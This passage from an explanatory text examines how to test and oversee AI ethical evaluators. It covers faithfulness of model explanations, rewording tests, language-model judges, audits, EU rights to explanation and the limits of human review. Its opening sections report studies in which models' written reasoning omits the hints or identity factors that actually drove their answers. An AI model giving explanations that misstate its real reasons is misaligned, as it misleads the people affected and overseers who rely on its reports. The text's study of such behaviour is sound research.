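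Researchers can test whether a model's explanation gives its real reasons by changing something they know will influence the answer and checking whether the explanation mentions it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor thought the answer was A, and looked at the cases where the model switched to the hinted answer. The model's written reasoning mentioned the hint in only 25% of those cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek's R1. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it.

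Those were mostly factual questions, and both models date from early 2025. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to ethics. The researchers changed one element of a question at a time, such as a person's race or actions, and measured how much each change affected the answer. They then compared the elements that had an effect with those the explanation cited. On questions designed to reveal social bias, they found cases where a person's identity influenced the answer but the explanation cited only the person's behaviour. An applicant given such an explanation would have no reason to suspect discrimination.

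The evidence from 2026 concerns legal norms more than moral dilemmas. In *Who judges the judges?*, Dussert (2026) used four small language models to check whether chatbot responses complied with European rules on matters such as data protection. In one recurrent failure, a model's written reasoning did not match its final output. This kind of unfaithfulness is at least easy to catch by reading both.

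With many commercial models, outsiders can no longer see the kind of reasoning that Chen and colleagues examined. Raina and colleagues paid for an average of 1,700 to 3,550 tokens (word fragments) of internal reasoning per case, depending on the instructions, but OpenAI returned at most a short summary of it. Under the simplest instructions, the summary was empty in half the cases. Raina and colleagues declined to grade the summaries because these might also be unfaithful. Secrecy and complexity compound each other here, because customers can't see the reasoning, and it might not be faithful even if they could.

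An unfaithful explanation, one that misstates what caused a verdict, can still give a person good reason to accept that one verdict. In ethics, unlike medicine, a sound argument supports its conclusion whoever or whatever produced it. If a chatbot advises against lying to a dying relative and gives a convincing argument, a user with time to think the argument through can accept it without knowing what caused the verdict. People who act on the verdict without understanding its reasons don't get even this benefit. And because the next verdict will come from the same hidden cause and not from the argument, hospital staff who have read ten good explanations still have no grounds to expect that the eleventh patient will get the treatment those explanations imply.

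### Testing an evaluator without agreed answers

If explanations can mislead, the alternative is to study the verdicts, most obviously by comparing them with human answers. The best-known early attempt to do this shows why a high score is not enough.

In 2021 the Allen Institute for AI released Delphi, a language model that judged short descriptions of conduct. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues trained it on 1.7 million examples of people's moral judgements, and human raters agreed with about 92% of its verdicts on new cases (*Can Machines Learn Morality?*, 2021). Delphi handled some changes of context impressively. It judged that killing a bear was wrong, that killing a bear to save your child was okay, and that killing a bear to please your child was wrong. But once the public could enter their own descriptions, users soon found that it would approve of genocide if genocide made everybody happy.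 Apparently a cheerful phrase could outweigh the act. Delphi gave no reasons, so users could only guess at the cause by trying variations.

Delphi could score 92% and still give the genocide verdict because its test cases resembled its training examples, and people who probe a system look for cases that don't. Modern chatbots wouldn't make Delphi's crude mistakes, but trying variations of a case is still the best way to find out what an evaluator's verdicts depend on, and it doesn't require anyone to know the right answer.

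One way to test a verdict is to reword the case without changing anything morally relevant and check whether the verdict stays the same. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) worded dilemmas in two ways, so that "yes" to one version meant the same as "no" to the other. Most of the models leaned towards "no" in both versions, and so reversed their advice. The human participants didn't show this bias. The models also showed it in everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts, and the researchers concluded that it probably comes from the extra training that turns a raw language model into a chatbot.

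Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tester writes 200 pairs of cases, and a few people with different moral views confirm that the two versions in each pair describe the same situation. They don't have to agree on what anyone should do in it, which would be much harder. The evaluator judges all 400 texts as acceptable or unacceptable and explains each verdict. The verdict changes in 24 pairs, or 12%. Only 3 of those 24 pairs have an explanation that mentions the wording.

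If two texts describe the same case and the evaluator approves of one and condemns the other, at least one of those verdicts is wrong. This holds even when a case is so finely balanced that either verdict is defensible, because then the evaluator was wrong to give a firm verdict at all. So the tester knows that at least 24 of the 400 verdicts, or 6%, are wrong, despite having no answer key and not knowing which ones. If the 200 pairs are typical of the cases the evaluator will judge, the true rate of changed verdicts is probably between about 8% and 17%.

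The explanations are worse than the verdicts. In 21 of the 24 pairs, they cite the facts of the case, which were the same both times and so can't explain why the verdict changed. In the other 3, they cite the wording. That is more faithful but no more reassuring, because the choice of words isn't a good reason for a verdict.

A language model can give different answers to identical text, so the tester should submit some cases twice without changes before attributing changed verdicts to the wording. If 200 identical pairs produced 10 changed verdicts, random variation would account for about 10 of the original 24, leaving about 14 for the wording. Since 3 pairs mention the wording, about 11 don't, which is still bad but about half the 21 there first seemed to be.

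The other 176 pairs prove less than one might hope. An evaluator that condemned everything would pass every rewording test.

Comparing cases that differ in one fact can expose an evaluator that gives the same verdict whatever the facts. The tester changes a fact that ought to matter, such as whether a patient consented, and sees whether the verdict changes. She then changes one that shouldn't matter, such as the patient's surname, and sees whether the verdict stays the same. People can disagree about whether a fact ought to matter, but the test still shows what they disagree about.

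With enough cases, a tester can measure how much each fact affects the verdict. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, did this for 75 model configurations. The dilemmas came from the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected 40 million human decisions about whom a self-driving car should spare. They vary nine factors, including age, social status, the number of people and whether they are crossing legally. For each factor, Takemoto calculated how much changing it shifts the probability of being spared, averaged over the other factors. If a model spares a group in 70% of cases when its members are young and 45% when they are elderly, the effect of age is 0.25.

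This gives every model a profile of nine numbers. If *mᵢ* is the model's effect for factor *i* and *hᵢ* is the human effect, the distance between the model's profile and the human one is *D* = √Σ(*mᵢ* − *hᵢ*)². Larger models were closer to people, but *D* was roughly proportional to size to the power −0.10, so a model ten times larger was only about 21% closer. Size accounted for about half of the variation between models.

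The profile is more useful for inspection than the distance, because quite different faults can produce the same distance. A model that differs from people by 0.3 on age and 0.4 on legality has a distance of 0.5, and so does a model that differs by 0.5 on social status alone. Closeness to people also isn't always desirable. Participants in the Moral Machine tended to spare people of high status over people of low status, and a hospital might well prefer an evaluator that departs from public opinion on this.

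An evaluator's verdicts can be compared with the opinions of a diverse panel. Takemoto's human benchmark pools answers from 233 countries and territories into one average, which may not match the views of any actual community. A panel chosen for differences in age, religion and background shows both the typical opinion and how widely opinions vary. If the panel splits 55 to 45, a confident verdict from the evaluator is a defect, whichever side it takes. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* found that models often fail to reproduce this variation. Even a diverse panel can share a prejudice, as it would have in 1955 about married women's jobs.

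### When models grade the reasons

Panels are slow and expensive, so developers increasingly use language models as judges. Anthropic, for example, had one copy of Claude grade another. If model judges could assess the quality of moral or legal reasons, developers could inspect far more verdicts than people could read.

The study of the European Court of Human Rights tested this. Article 10 of the European Convention, which protects freedom of expression, calls for a four-step analysis: whether the state interfered, whether the interference was lawful, whether it had a legitimate aim, and whether it was necessary in a democratic society. Three senior law students trained in the Court's case law compared GPT-5.4's analysis with the Court's. They recorded whether each step was present and rated how comprehensive it was from 1 to 5. Three language models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek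 V4 Pro) did the same.

The judges matched the students 96% to 98% of the time on whether a step was present, but did much worse on how good it was. Each judge's scores for comprehensiveness correlated only weakly with the students' average, at 0.16 to 0.33, where 1 would be a perfect match in ranking. The judges agreed somewhat better with each other, at 0.41 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Raina and colleagues conclude that the judges' scores follow a pattern that models share rather than human judgement.

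On the same scale, agreement among the students was only 0.09, mostly because they gave nearly everything a 4 or a 5. When almost all ratings are that high, chance alone would produce a lot of agreement, so agreeing raises the score very little. The students' ratings were within one point of each other 87% of the time.

The study doesn't mention that the same crowding of scores also weakens the case against the judges. If the students' scores barely distinguish one analysis from another, no judge can track them closely. Under a standard correction for noisy ratings, even a perfect judge could hardly have reached a correlation above about 0.5 with these students' average. GPT-5.5's correlation of 0.33 is therefore mediocre rather than hopeless. The judges weren't always consistent with each other either, and their agreement on how concise the analyses were was only 0.08.

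In *Tergek v Türkiye*, a prisoner complained that the authorities had withheld printed material sent from outside. The Court accepted the restriction partly because staff can't reasonably check large numbers of photocopies for hidden messages, whereas published books pose less of a problem. GPT-5.4 covered the necessity step but missed this practical point, so its analysis scored 2 out of 5, although a checklist would have recorded the step as present.

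On yes-or-no checklists covering 49 annotated examples, Dussert's small judges agreed with the human annotations 51.5% to 69.1% of the time; random guessing would give 50%. Reordering the questions lowered one judge's agreement by as much as 25 percentage points. These models could run on a laptop, and larger ones should do better. But a judge still needs the same rewording and reordering tests as the evaluator it grades.

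Dussert suggests using several judges and sending a case to a person when they disagree. This is sensible, but it won't catch errors that the models share, and the three large judges' agreement would be most misleading in those cases.

### Logs and outside audits

All these tests show how an evaluator behaves in general, but anyone who wants to know what happened in a particular case needs a record of it. A useful log would contain the text the evaluator received, its instructions, the versions of the model and the standard, the verdict, the explanation and what anyone then did about it. Without the version numbers, even the developer may be unable to reproduce a verdict from before the last update.

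Pinacho-Davidson (2026), in *Operational Assurance for LLM-Based Systems under Governance Opacity*, argues that most organisations should concentrate their checks on this level. A hospital that rents a language model from a large company can't inspect the company's internal processes or demand to see how it trained the model. But the hospital controls its own application: the instructions, the documents the model consults and the rules about who acts on the output. It also knows who will use the system and how a mistake would affect them. He borrows the "zero trust" principle from computer security, under which an organisation assumes no component is reliable and keeps verifying each one.

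His proposal includes digitally signed explanation reports, so that an appeal body can confirm that nobody has rewritten a report since the operator issued it. The signature doesn't show whether the explanation gave the system's real reasons, and an operator could sign a plausible but false one. Keeping logs of ethical verdicts also raises a privacy problem, because they accumulate intimate details like those the woman with the indebted brother typed into her chatbot.

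Pinacho-Davidson also ranks the harmful responses testers find by how easily they arise. One that appears in ordinary conversation is worse than one that takes elaborate manipulation to produce, since ordinary users will run into it by accident. By that measure, a verdict that flips when someone rephrases a question is a serious fault, because people rephrase questions all the time.

The argument for outside audits is that an operator can do all this and still hide the results. Mökander and colleagues define *ethics-based auditing* as a structured process that checks whether an entity's past or present behaviour is consistent with relevant principles or norms. For a forum's screening software, an auditor might examine the rationale for its decisions (a functionality audit), read the source code (a code audit), or measure which users' posts it removes and what happens to them (an impact audit).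 Reading a language model's code reveals little, so its auditors have to rely mostly on functionality and impact audits.

Mökander and colleagues favour audits but are candid about what can go wrong:

- *Access.* Owners want to protect trade secrets. An auditor who doesn't know which users belong to a minority can't find out whether the software flags them more often, and giving the auditor that information creates a privacy risk of its own.
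- *Independence.* Internal auditors work for the organisation they examine, and commercial ones want to keep their clients. One suggested deterrent is to revoke the licences of both the auditor and the system's owner when a system fails.
- *Gaming.* Volkswagen installed software that cut its diesel cars' emissions during official tests. An evaluator's owner could likewise tune it to the cases that auditors are known to use.
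- *Changes after the audit.* Developers keep updating their systems, and behaviour in a test environment is an imperfect guide to behaviour in use, so audits have to continue after launch.

A regulator with enough money and the legal power to demand access, keep its test cases secret and return without notice would solve many of these problems. Even then, an auditor can only check a system against principles that someone has already chosen. If a hospital has decided to put smokers at the back of the queue, an audit can establish whether the software applies the policy consistently and whether its explanations disclose it. Whether to have the policy is for the hospital and the public to debate, though an audit makes that debate easier to start by revealing the choice.

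### The right to an explanation in the EU

In the European Union, people's main right to learn how an automated decision about them was made comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects.

In the leading case, C-203/22, an Austrian phone operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her credit insufficient. Dun & Bradstreet didn't adequately explain how the assessment was made. In February 2025 the judges ruled that it must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that the customer can understand which of her personal data it used and how, according to the Court of Justice of the EU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025). Handing over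 an algorithm isn't enough, but it could be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

That last suggestion amounts to the test of changing one fact, applied to a single person's case. It suits a credit score with a dozen inputs. It is harder to use with an evaluator built on a language model, because the operator can rerun the case with one fact changed but may not be able to say why the verdict changed. The ruling requires an explanation of what the system actually did, so a fluent account generated afterwards would satisfy it only if that account were faithful. Given the evidence about hints and hidden bias, an operator can't assume that it is.

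The Court also ruled that a company invoking trade secrets must give the information to a data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interest against the customer's. National law can't impose a blanket ban on access whenever a trade secret is involved.

BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation, interprets the judgment as confirming a genuine right to an explanation detailed enough for people to decide whether to complain. However, *The Right to Explanation* (2025), a law journal article, notes that the right's effectiveness remains contested because enforcement has practical limits and complex models are hard to explain in terms people understand.

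The EU's AI Act provides a second right. Under *Article 86*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, a person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" from the organisation that used an AI system, covering the system's part in a decision and the decision's main elements. The right applies when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the GDPR's rules on solely automated decisions, Article 86 also covers decisions that people make on the basis of a system's output.

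The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers only systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, excluding critical infrastructure. The list includes triage of emergency patients, screening of job applicants and software that watches for cheating in exams. It doesn't include ordinary moral advice from a chatbot or the removal of a forum post. BEUC adds that Article 86 doesn't apply where the GDPR already provides the explanation.

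The timetable adds to the confusion. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. According to the amended text in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, most of the Act, including Article 86, has applied since 2 August 2026, but the rules that classify the listed systems as high-risk don't apply until 2 December 2027. If a patient demanded an explanation under Article 86 today, the hospital might well reply that no system yet counts as high-risk, and it isn't obvious who would win. BEUC wants official guidelines on how to apply the article and a duty to offer explanations without being asked. It warns that the right could otherwise become a formality.

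The GDPR may change too. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced in October that member states had agreed on a position on simplifying the EU's data protection and privacy rules. White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that this position was a starting point for negotiations with the other EU institutions. The ruling in the phone customer's case stands until those negotiations produce a new law.

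## Keeping people in control of the verdicts

A patient who learns why software put her at the back of a queue still needs someone who can move her forward. Institutions that use automated evaluators usually promise that a person can intervene, such as a nurse who confirms each ranking or a moderator who can release a held message. That person's control over the verdict depends on what they know, how long they have to decide and what happens to them when they disagree with the software.

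### What control requires

The best-known philosophical account of control over software grew out of a debate about weapons. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven argue that a person who presses the final button may still lack control, and that people can control a system without intervening when it acts. They propose two conditions for control, tracking and tracing.

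*Tracking* means the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that matter for those reasons. Suppose a hospital decides that smoking shouldn't count against anyone who needs a bed. If the software still moves a patient down the list because of the word "smoker", it fails this condition, even if a nurse approves every ranking.

*Tracing* means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and how it may affect people, and knows that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. A manager who bought the software after a short demonstration probably doesn't meet this condition, and neither does a nurse who was only taught how to operate it.

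A system can meet one condition and fail the other. A moderator who wrote the list of banned words for a forum's filter knows exactly what the filter will do, so it meets the tracing condition. But it will also delete a post in which a victim quotes a threat, which the moderator never wanted, so it fails tracking. A language model might handle that post well but fail tracing, because nobody at the forum understands what it will do with the next one.

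Tracking doesn't settle whose reasons should count when managers want empty beds and patients want longer stays. Tracking is also hard to verify, because without a faithful explanation the hospital can see that past verdicts fitted its reasons but can't be sure the next one will.

Wood and Rebera argue for keeping a person involved because people notice morally important features of a situation that nobody can write down as rules. They reason that developers would already have programmed any that they could. In their example, a security system flags an unarmed man as a threat, and someone looks at the footage, sees no weapon and prevents a tragedy. The argument is more convincing against rule-based software than against language models, which respond to many considerations that nobody wrote down, but it still supports having someone look at unusual cases.

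### When the person steps in

Under *approval before action*, no verdict takes effect until a person approves it. This suits decisions that nobody can undo, such as withdrawing a treatment, but it takes staff time and delays action. If a forum's software judged 10,000 posts a day and each check took two minutes, checking would take 333 hours a day, or about 42 people working eight-hour shifts. Even an urgent warning about a gas leak would have to wait in the queue.

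Under *supervision with a veto*, the software acts unless someone stops it. This takes far less staff time because one supervisor can watch many decisions, but if the supervisor is distracted, a verdict takes effect instead of waiting as it would for an approver. A veto is also worthless if there is no time to use it. Wood and Rebera's example is high-frequency trading, where no human is fast enough to intervene. A forum could give its supervisors time by delaying each removal by ten minutes.

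*Later review* happens after the verdict has taken effect, either on a sample of cases or when somebody appeals. The reviewer can spend an hour on a case and compare it with fifty similar ones, which may reveal a pattern that no single case would. But reversing a verdict can't give a patient the hospital bed that somebody else used last month. Appeals also give a skewed picture, because people contest refusals but rarely undeserved approvals, and they won't appeal if they never learn that software judged them.

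An institution can combine these approaches. For example, a hospital might require approval before the software lowers a patient's priority, but review only a sample of the increases.

### Whether review reduces errors

Adding a reviewer doesn't necessarily reduce the number of errors, since reviewers make mistakes too. Suppose an evaluator gives 1,000 verdicts and 50 are wrong. A reviewer checks them all, catches 40% of the wrong ones and wrongly overturns 2% of the 950 right ones. She corrects 20 errors but introduces 19, so 49 remain. At two minutes per case, the institution pays for about 33 hours of work to reduce the total by one error.

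If she catches 80% instead, only 10 of the original errors survive. With the 19 new ones, 29 remain, which is a real improvement.

More generally, let *e* be the share of verdicts that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong verdicts that the reviewer catches, and *f* the share of right verdicts that she wrongly overturns. After review, the share of wrong verdicts is *e*(1 − *c*) + *f*(1 − *e*). Review reduces errors only if *ce* is greater than *f*(1 − *e*). In this example, she has to catch more than 38% of the wrong verdicts for review to reduce errors.

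As the software improves, it gets harder for a reviewer to correct as many errors as she introduces. If only 10 of the 1,000 verdicts are wrong, the reviewer who catches 80% of errors corrects 8 but wrongly overturns about 20 of the 990 right verdicts, so the total rises from 10 errors to about 22. Even if she caught all 10, about 20 errors would remain, so she can reduce the total only by overturning fewer right verdicts.

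It can therefore be better to review less. Suppose 35 of the 50 errors are among the 200 verdicts to which the evaluator assigns the lowest confidence, and the reviewer checks only those 200. She catches 80% of the 35, which is 28, and wrongly overturns about 3 of the 165 correct verdicts. That leaves about 25 errors, compared with 29 when she checked everything, and she has five times as long for each case. But nobody reviews the other 15 errors, to which the evaluator assigned higher confidence, so the institution should also check a random sample of the verdicts she skipped.

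In these totals, every error counts equally, but a hospital might accept 19 patients wrongly moved up the queue in return for restoring the places of 20 whom the software had wrongly moved down. Counting errors this way also assumes that everyone agrees which verdicts are wrong. A reviewer who overturns a moral verdict may only hold a different view, so the institution needs to tell her which standard to apply.

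### Why reviewers miss errors

Whether review is worthwhile thus depends heavily on the catch rate, and the evidence on that is discouraging. Automation bias lowers the catch rate in two ways. People follow a wrong recommendation (an error of commission), or they overlook a problem because the software didn't flag it (an error of omission). A moderator who sees only flagged posts can't find the threats that the software missed.

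In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) measured errors of commission by asking 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists classified about 80% correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Even the most experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. The radiologists were trained for this task, and it had known answers. Reviewers of moral verdicts usually lack known answers to learn from, which could make them rely on the software more, although some will have strong convictions that could reduce their reliance on it.

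*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025) reports the largest recent trial of human review, run by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. About 1,400 professionals in human resources and banking, from Italy and Germany, made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system that either discriminated or was programmed to be fair. They were equally likely to follow the recommendations of either system, so their oversight didn't prevent the discrimination. Decisions made with the fair system showed less gender bias, though the participants' own biases still affected their decisions. In later interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

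Discrimination is often invisible in a single case, because each rejected applicant has some plausible weakness. A reviewer who approves cases one at a time may never see that women with a given weakness are rejected while men with the same weakness are not. Reviewing many cases together later is a better way to find this pattern.

Errors are also harder to find when they are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for objects in cluttered pictures. Participants missed 7% of the objects when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Searching pictures differs from judging moral cases, but people who review mostly correct verdicts are also looking for something rare. If 95% of verdicts are right, a reviewer who approves everything is right 95% of the time and has little reason to change the habit.

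Some reviewers have too little time to disagree with a system's verdict. In 2023, ProPublica reported that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna had rejected over 300,000 payment requests in two months using software that flagged mismatches between diagnoses and treatments. The doctors reportedly spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each request, which isn't long enough to open a patient's file. Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete and said the system was meant to speed up payment for routine claims.

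Other reviewers have time to check a verdict but lack the information. A nurse who can see a patient's rank but not the notes behind it has no grounds for changing the rank. Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *LAAF*, reviewed 122 studies on who answers for the output of language models. Researchers often call for human oversight without specifying who reviews the output, on what evidence, or with what authority to overrule it. Patients can't rely on a hospital's promise of "a human in the loop" if its policy leaves out these details.

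Wood and Rebera add that judgement may be a finite resource, so an institution that uses it on hundreds of trivial approvals will have less left for a difficult case at the end of the shift. Office procedures can also discourage disagreement. In many systems, approving a verdict takes one click, while overriding it requires a written justification and perhaps a conversation with a supervisor.

### Who takes the blame

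Institutions also appoint reviewers so that somebody will answer for the verdict. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that if a system learns from experience, its makers and users may be unable to predict or control what it does, and then it seems unfair to blame any of them for the result.

Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, give three causes of gaps in accountability: no single person controls every step that leads to the harm, the systems act faster than people can intervene, and legal rules assume human decisions made one after another. But they also argue that calling systems "autonomous" makes these gaps look more inevitable than they are, because people chose the system's objectives, its permissions and where to use it. That argument is right about the decision to install ranking software in a hospital, but it is less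 helpful to the patient in eleventh place, since nobody chose to put her there.

The tracing condition is meant to prevent this gap by requiring that someone understand the system well enough to answer for it. An institution can appear to close the gap by naming as reviewer a junior employee who has no such understanding and no real power. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone" (2019). Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the employee absorbs the blame and protects the system and the company that sells it.

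*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) examined how responsible overseers feel when software narrows their choices. In the experiment, 274 participants each watched ten short videos of a delivery drone's flights. In every video, the drone got into trouble, six possible actions appeared, and the participant had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. A simulated AI greyed out the actions it classed as unsafe. Participants could choose from six, four, two or one of the actions, depending on their group. In the first nine flights, the AI left the correct action available. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that everyone would experience a failure before rating their responsibility on a seven-point scale.

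Participants with a single available action felt less responsible than those in the other groups. They also felt that they knew less and had contributed less to the crash. There was no significant difference between having two, four and six actions. (The paper is inconsistent about how participants judged the AI: the abstract says their ratings of its responsibility didn't change between groups, but the results include a significant difference.)

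The group with one action also chose more accurately, but that was almost inevitable because the software had already picked the right answer. More surprisingly, people with two actions did no better than people with six, perhaps because the AI had removed only options they would have ruled out themselves. So the overseers chose more accurately only when the design left them nothing to decide. Faas and colleagues accept that this raises the question of whether the law should require human oversight in such cases.

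They suggest that designers can remove bad options without making overseers feel less responsible, as long as a meaningful choice remains. They also recognize that a company could abuse this by offering a choice that makes no difference. Their participants could always reject every action, but doing so couldn't save the drone, and they did it in fewer than 2% of decisions. A moderator who can only confirm a ban or send it to a team that never replies has a similar choice.

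The experiment measured how responsible people felt, not how responsible they were. The participants presumably had little experience with drones, and no real drone could crash. Still, a company can't show that its reviewers have control by reporting that they feel responsible.

### Green's case against oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues that rules requiring a human reviewer can do more harm than having none. He surveyed 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made solely by software, some preserve officials' discretion, and some require human involvement to be "meaningful". All of them depend on people being able to spot and correct an algorithm's mistakes, and Green reads the research as showing that people mostly can't.

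If Green is right, human oversight policies give a false sense of security. An agency that wants a controversial tool can answer every complaint about its accuracy or fairness by pointing to the official who makes the final decision. The public accepts a tool it might otherwise have rejected, and when something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the official. In this way, Green argues, the policies legitimise flawed algorithms.

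He wants the burden of proof to move to the agency, but he doesn't conclude that governments should let the software run without people. Before adopting an algorithm, the agency would have to justify using one for that decision at all and produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

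Some reviewers do catch errors. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For a time, a technical fault caused the software to show some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the software's recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. Besides the score, they had details from the call and could look up the family's records. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's trial had much less to compare the recommendation with. This suggests that Green's criticism is strongest where the reviewer has only the information the software used.

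Another reply is that human decisions do more than catch errors. Susienka's defendant, who faces life in prison, is owed a judge who understands what the sentence means, even if the judge is no more accurate than the software. But this argument supports human review only if the reviewer considers each case, which someone who approves a verdict every 1.2 seconds doesn't do.

Green's remedy has weaknesses. An agency can write a persuasive justification for a bad tool, and few members of the public will read it. But the agency has to justify the tool before spending the money and retraining its staff, which is a better time to consider whether to use it.

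### Signs of failure and how to repair it

Institutions rarely need to guess whether their reviewers are effective, since they can measure it.

The easiest figure to collect is how often reviewers override the evaluator. If 5% of verdicts are wrong, the reviewer in the earlier example who catches 80% of the errors would overturn 59 of every 1,000 verdicts. A rate of 1 in 1,000 means either that the evaluator is nearly perfect or that nobody is checking properly. A higher rate isn't necessarily reassuring, because the reviewer who catches only 40% of the errors still overturns 39 verdicts, and nearly half of those overrides are mistakes. An independent second reviewer should therefore check a sample of both approvals and overrides. If staff hold back because overriding takes more work or counts against them, the institution can make approving and overriding take the same effort and stop treating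 overrides as lost productivity.

Very short review times are another warning sign. A person reading 240 words a minute needs two and a half minutes to read a 600-word case. Unless the cases are obvious spam, reviewers who typically approve them in 15 seconds are not reading them. Telling reviewers to be more careful won't help if they have 300 cases to finish in a day. The institution has to give them fewer cases, which means deciding which verdicts most need a person.

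The most direct test is to plant errors and count how many the reviewers catch. Airport security services do this by inserting images of weapons into X-ray pictures of real luggage. A hospital could add fictitious patients whose rankings clearly break its own policy, such as two whose records differ only in surname but who are far apart in the queue. The planted cases must never affect a real patient's place.

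Small tests can give misleading estimates of how many errors a reviewer catches. If a reviewer catches 20 of 50 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 40%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 27% to 54%. With 200 planted errors, the margin is roughly seven percentage points either way. Planting errors also makes errors more frequent, which may help reviewers stay alert.

When reviewers miss planted errors, the fix depends on why they missed them. If they saw only the score, they need to see the patient's notes too. Reviewers who had the notes but still followed the software could record their own view before seeing its verdict, at least in some cases. If reviewers still catch few of the errors, the institution should stop presenting them as a safeguard. It can then give the automated evaluator less authority, or publish the error rate and justify using the verdicts without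 review.

### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use. According to the current text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people assigned to oversight must be able, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor it for anomalies;
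- remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output, which the article calls automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure.

When a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, such as their face, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

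The article goes well beyond putting a person in the loop, because it covers both understanding and the power to intervene. Its treatment of automation bias is weaker, because a radiologist can know about the bias and still accept a wrong suggestion. It doesn't specify what share of errors an overseer should catch. Technical standards could fill in such details, but AESIA (2025), Spain's agency for supervising AI, said the European standard on human oversight was still under development and published practical recommendations to use in the meantime. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records only one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

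The amendments of July 2026 postponed Article 14 without changing its wording. Under the regulation by the European Parliament and Council, it applies from 2 December 2027 to systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products, such as medical devices, that other EU safety laws cover.

Systems already in use before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private employer that installs applicant-screening software in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design might never have to meet Article 14.

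Article 22 of the GDPR already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply when the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, when a law authorises it, or when the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

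Organisations could easily avoid Article 22 if any human involvement meant that a decision was not "solely" automated. European data protection authorities partly addressed this in guidelines adopted in 2018, which require the involvement to be more than a token gesture and to come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the EU went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, ruling that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to offer a contract. By the same reasoning, a company that produces moral risk scores for job applicants might be bound by Article 22, even though the employer's staff formally make the decision.

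In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 of the GDPR as a list of the conditions under which fully automated decisions are allowed. A company could rely on the exception for decisions necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the decision. That would settle whether automation can be "necessary" for a contract that staff could handle, which is now debatable. But EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, warned that automated decisions could become the default in employment, credit and access to services, with human intervention reduced to a formality.

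The proposal does not seem to have persuaded member states. In March, EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that the changes to Article 22 appeared to have been dropped from the compromise text the Council of the EU was discussing. White reported in October that talks on a final text couldn't start until the European Parliament had agreed a position. The original Article 22 remains in force until a new law replaces it.

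## Protecting the judgement of people who take machine advice

Article 22 covers decisions that software makes about people. It doesn't help someone who freely follows a chatbot's advice. That person still makes the decision, so a reviewer would have nothing to overturn. But the person may not be able to explain their choice, and if they ask for advice often enough, they may get worse at deciding without help.

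### Doing the right thing without knowing why

O'Neill and colleagues illustrate the problem with another story about Flora, the diner who wanted to do right by animals. She is visiting her grandmother, who has lovingly prepared grilled chicken. Suppose that eating it is the best choice given everything Flora values, and her ethics assistant tells her so. She eats it only because the assistant recommended it. It doesn't occur to her that her grandmother went to some trouble, or that accepting the meal would show respect.

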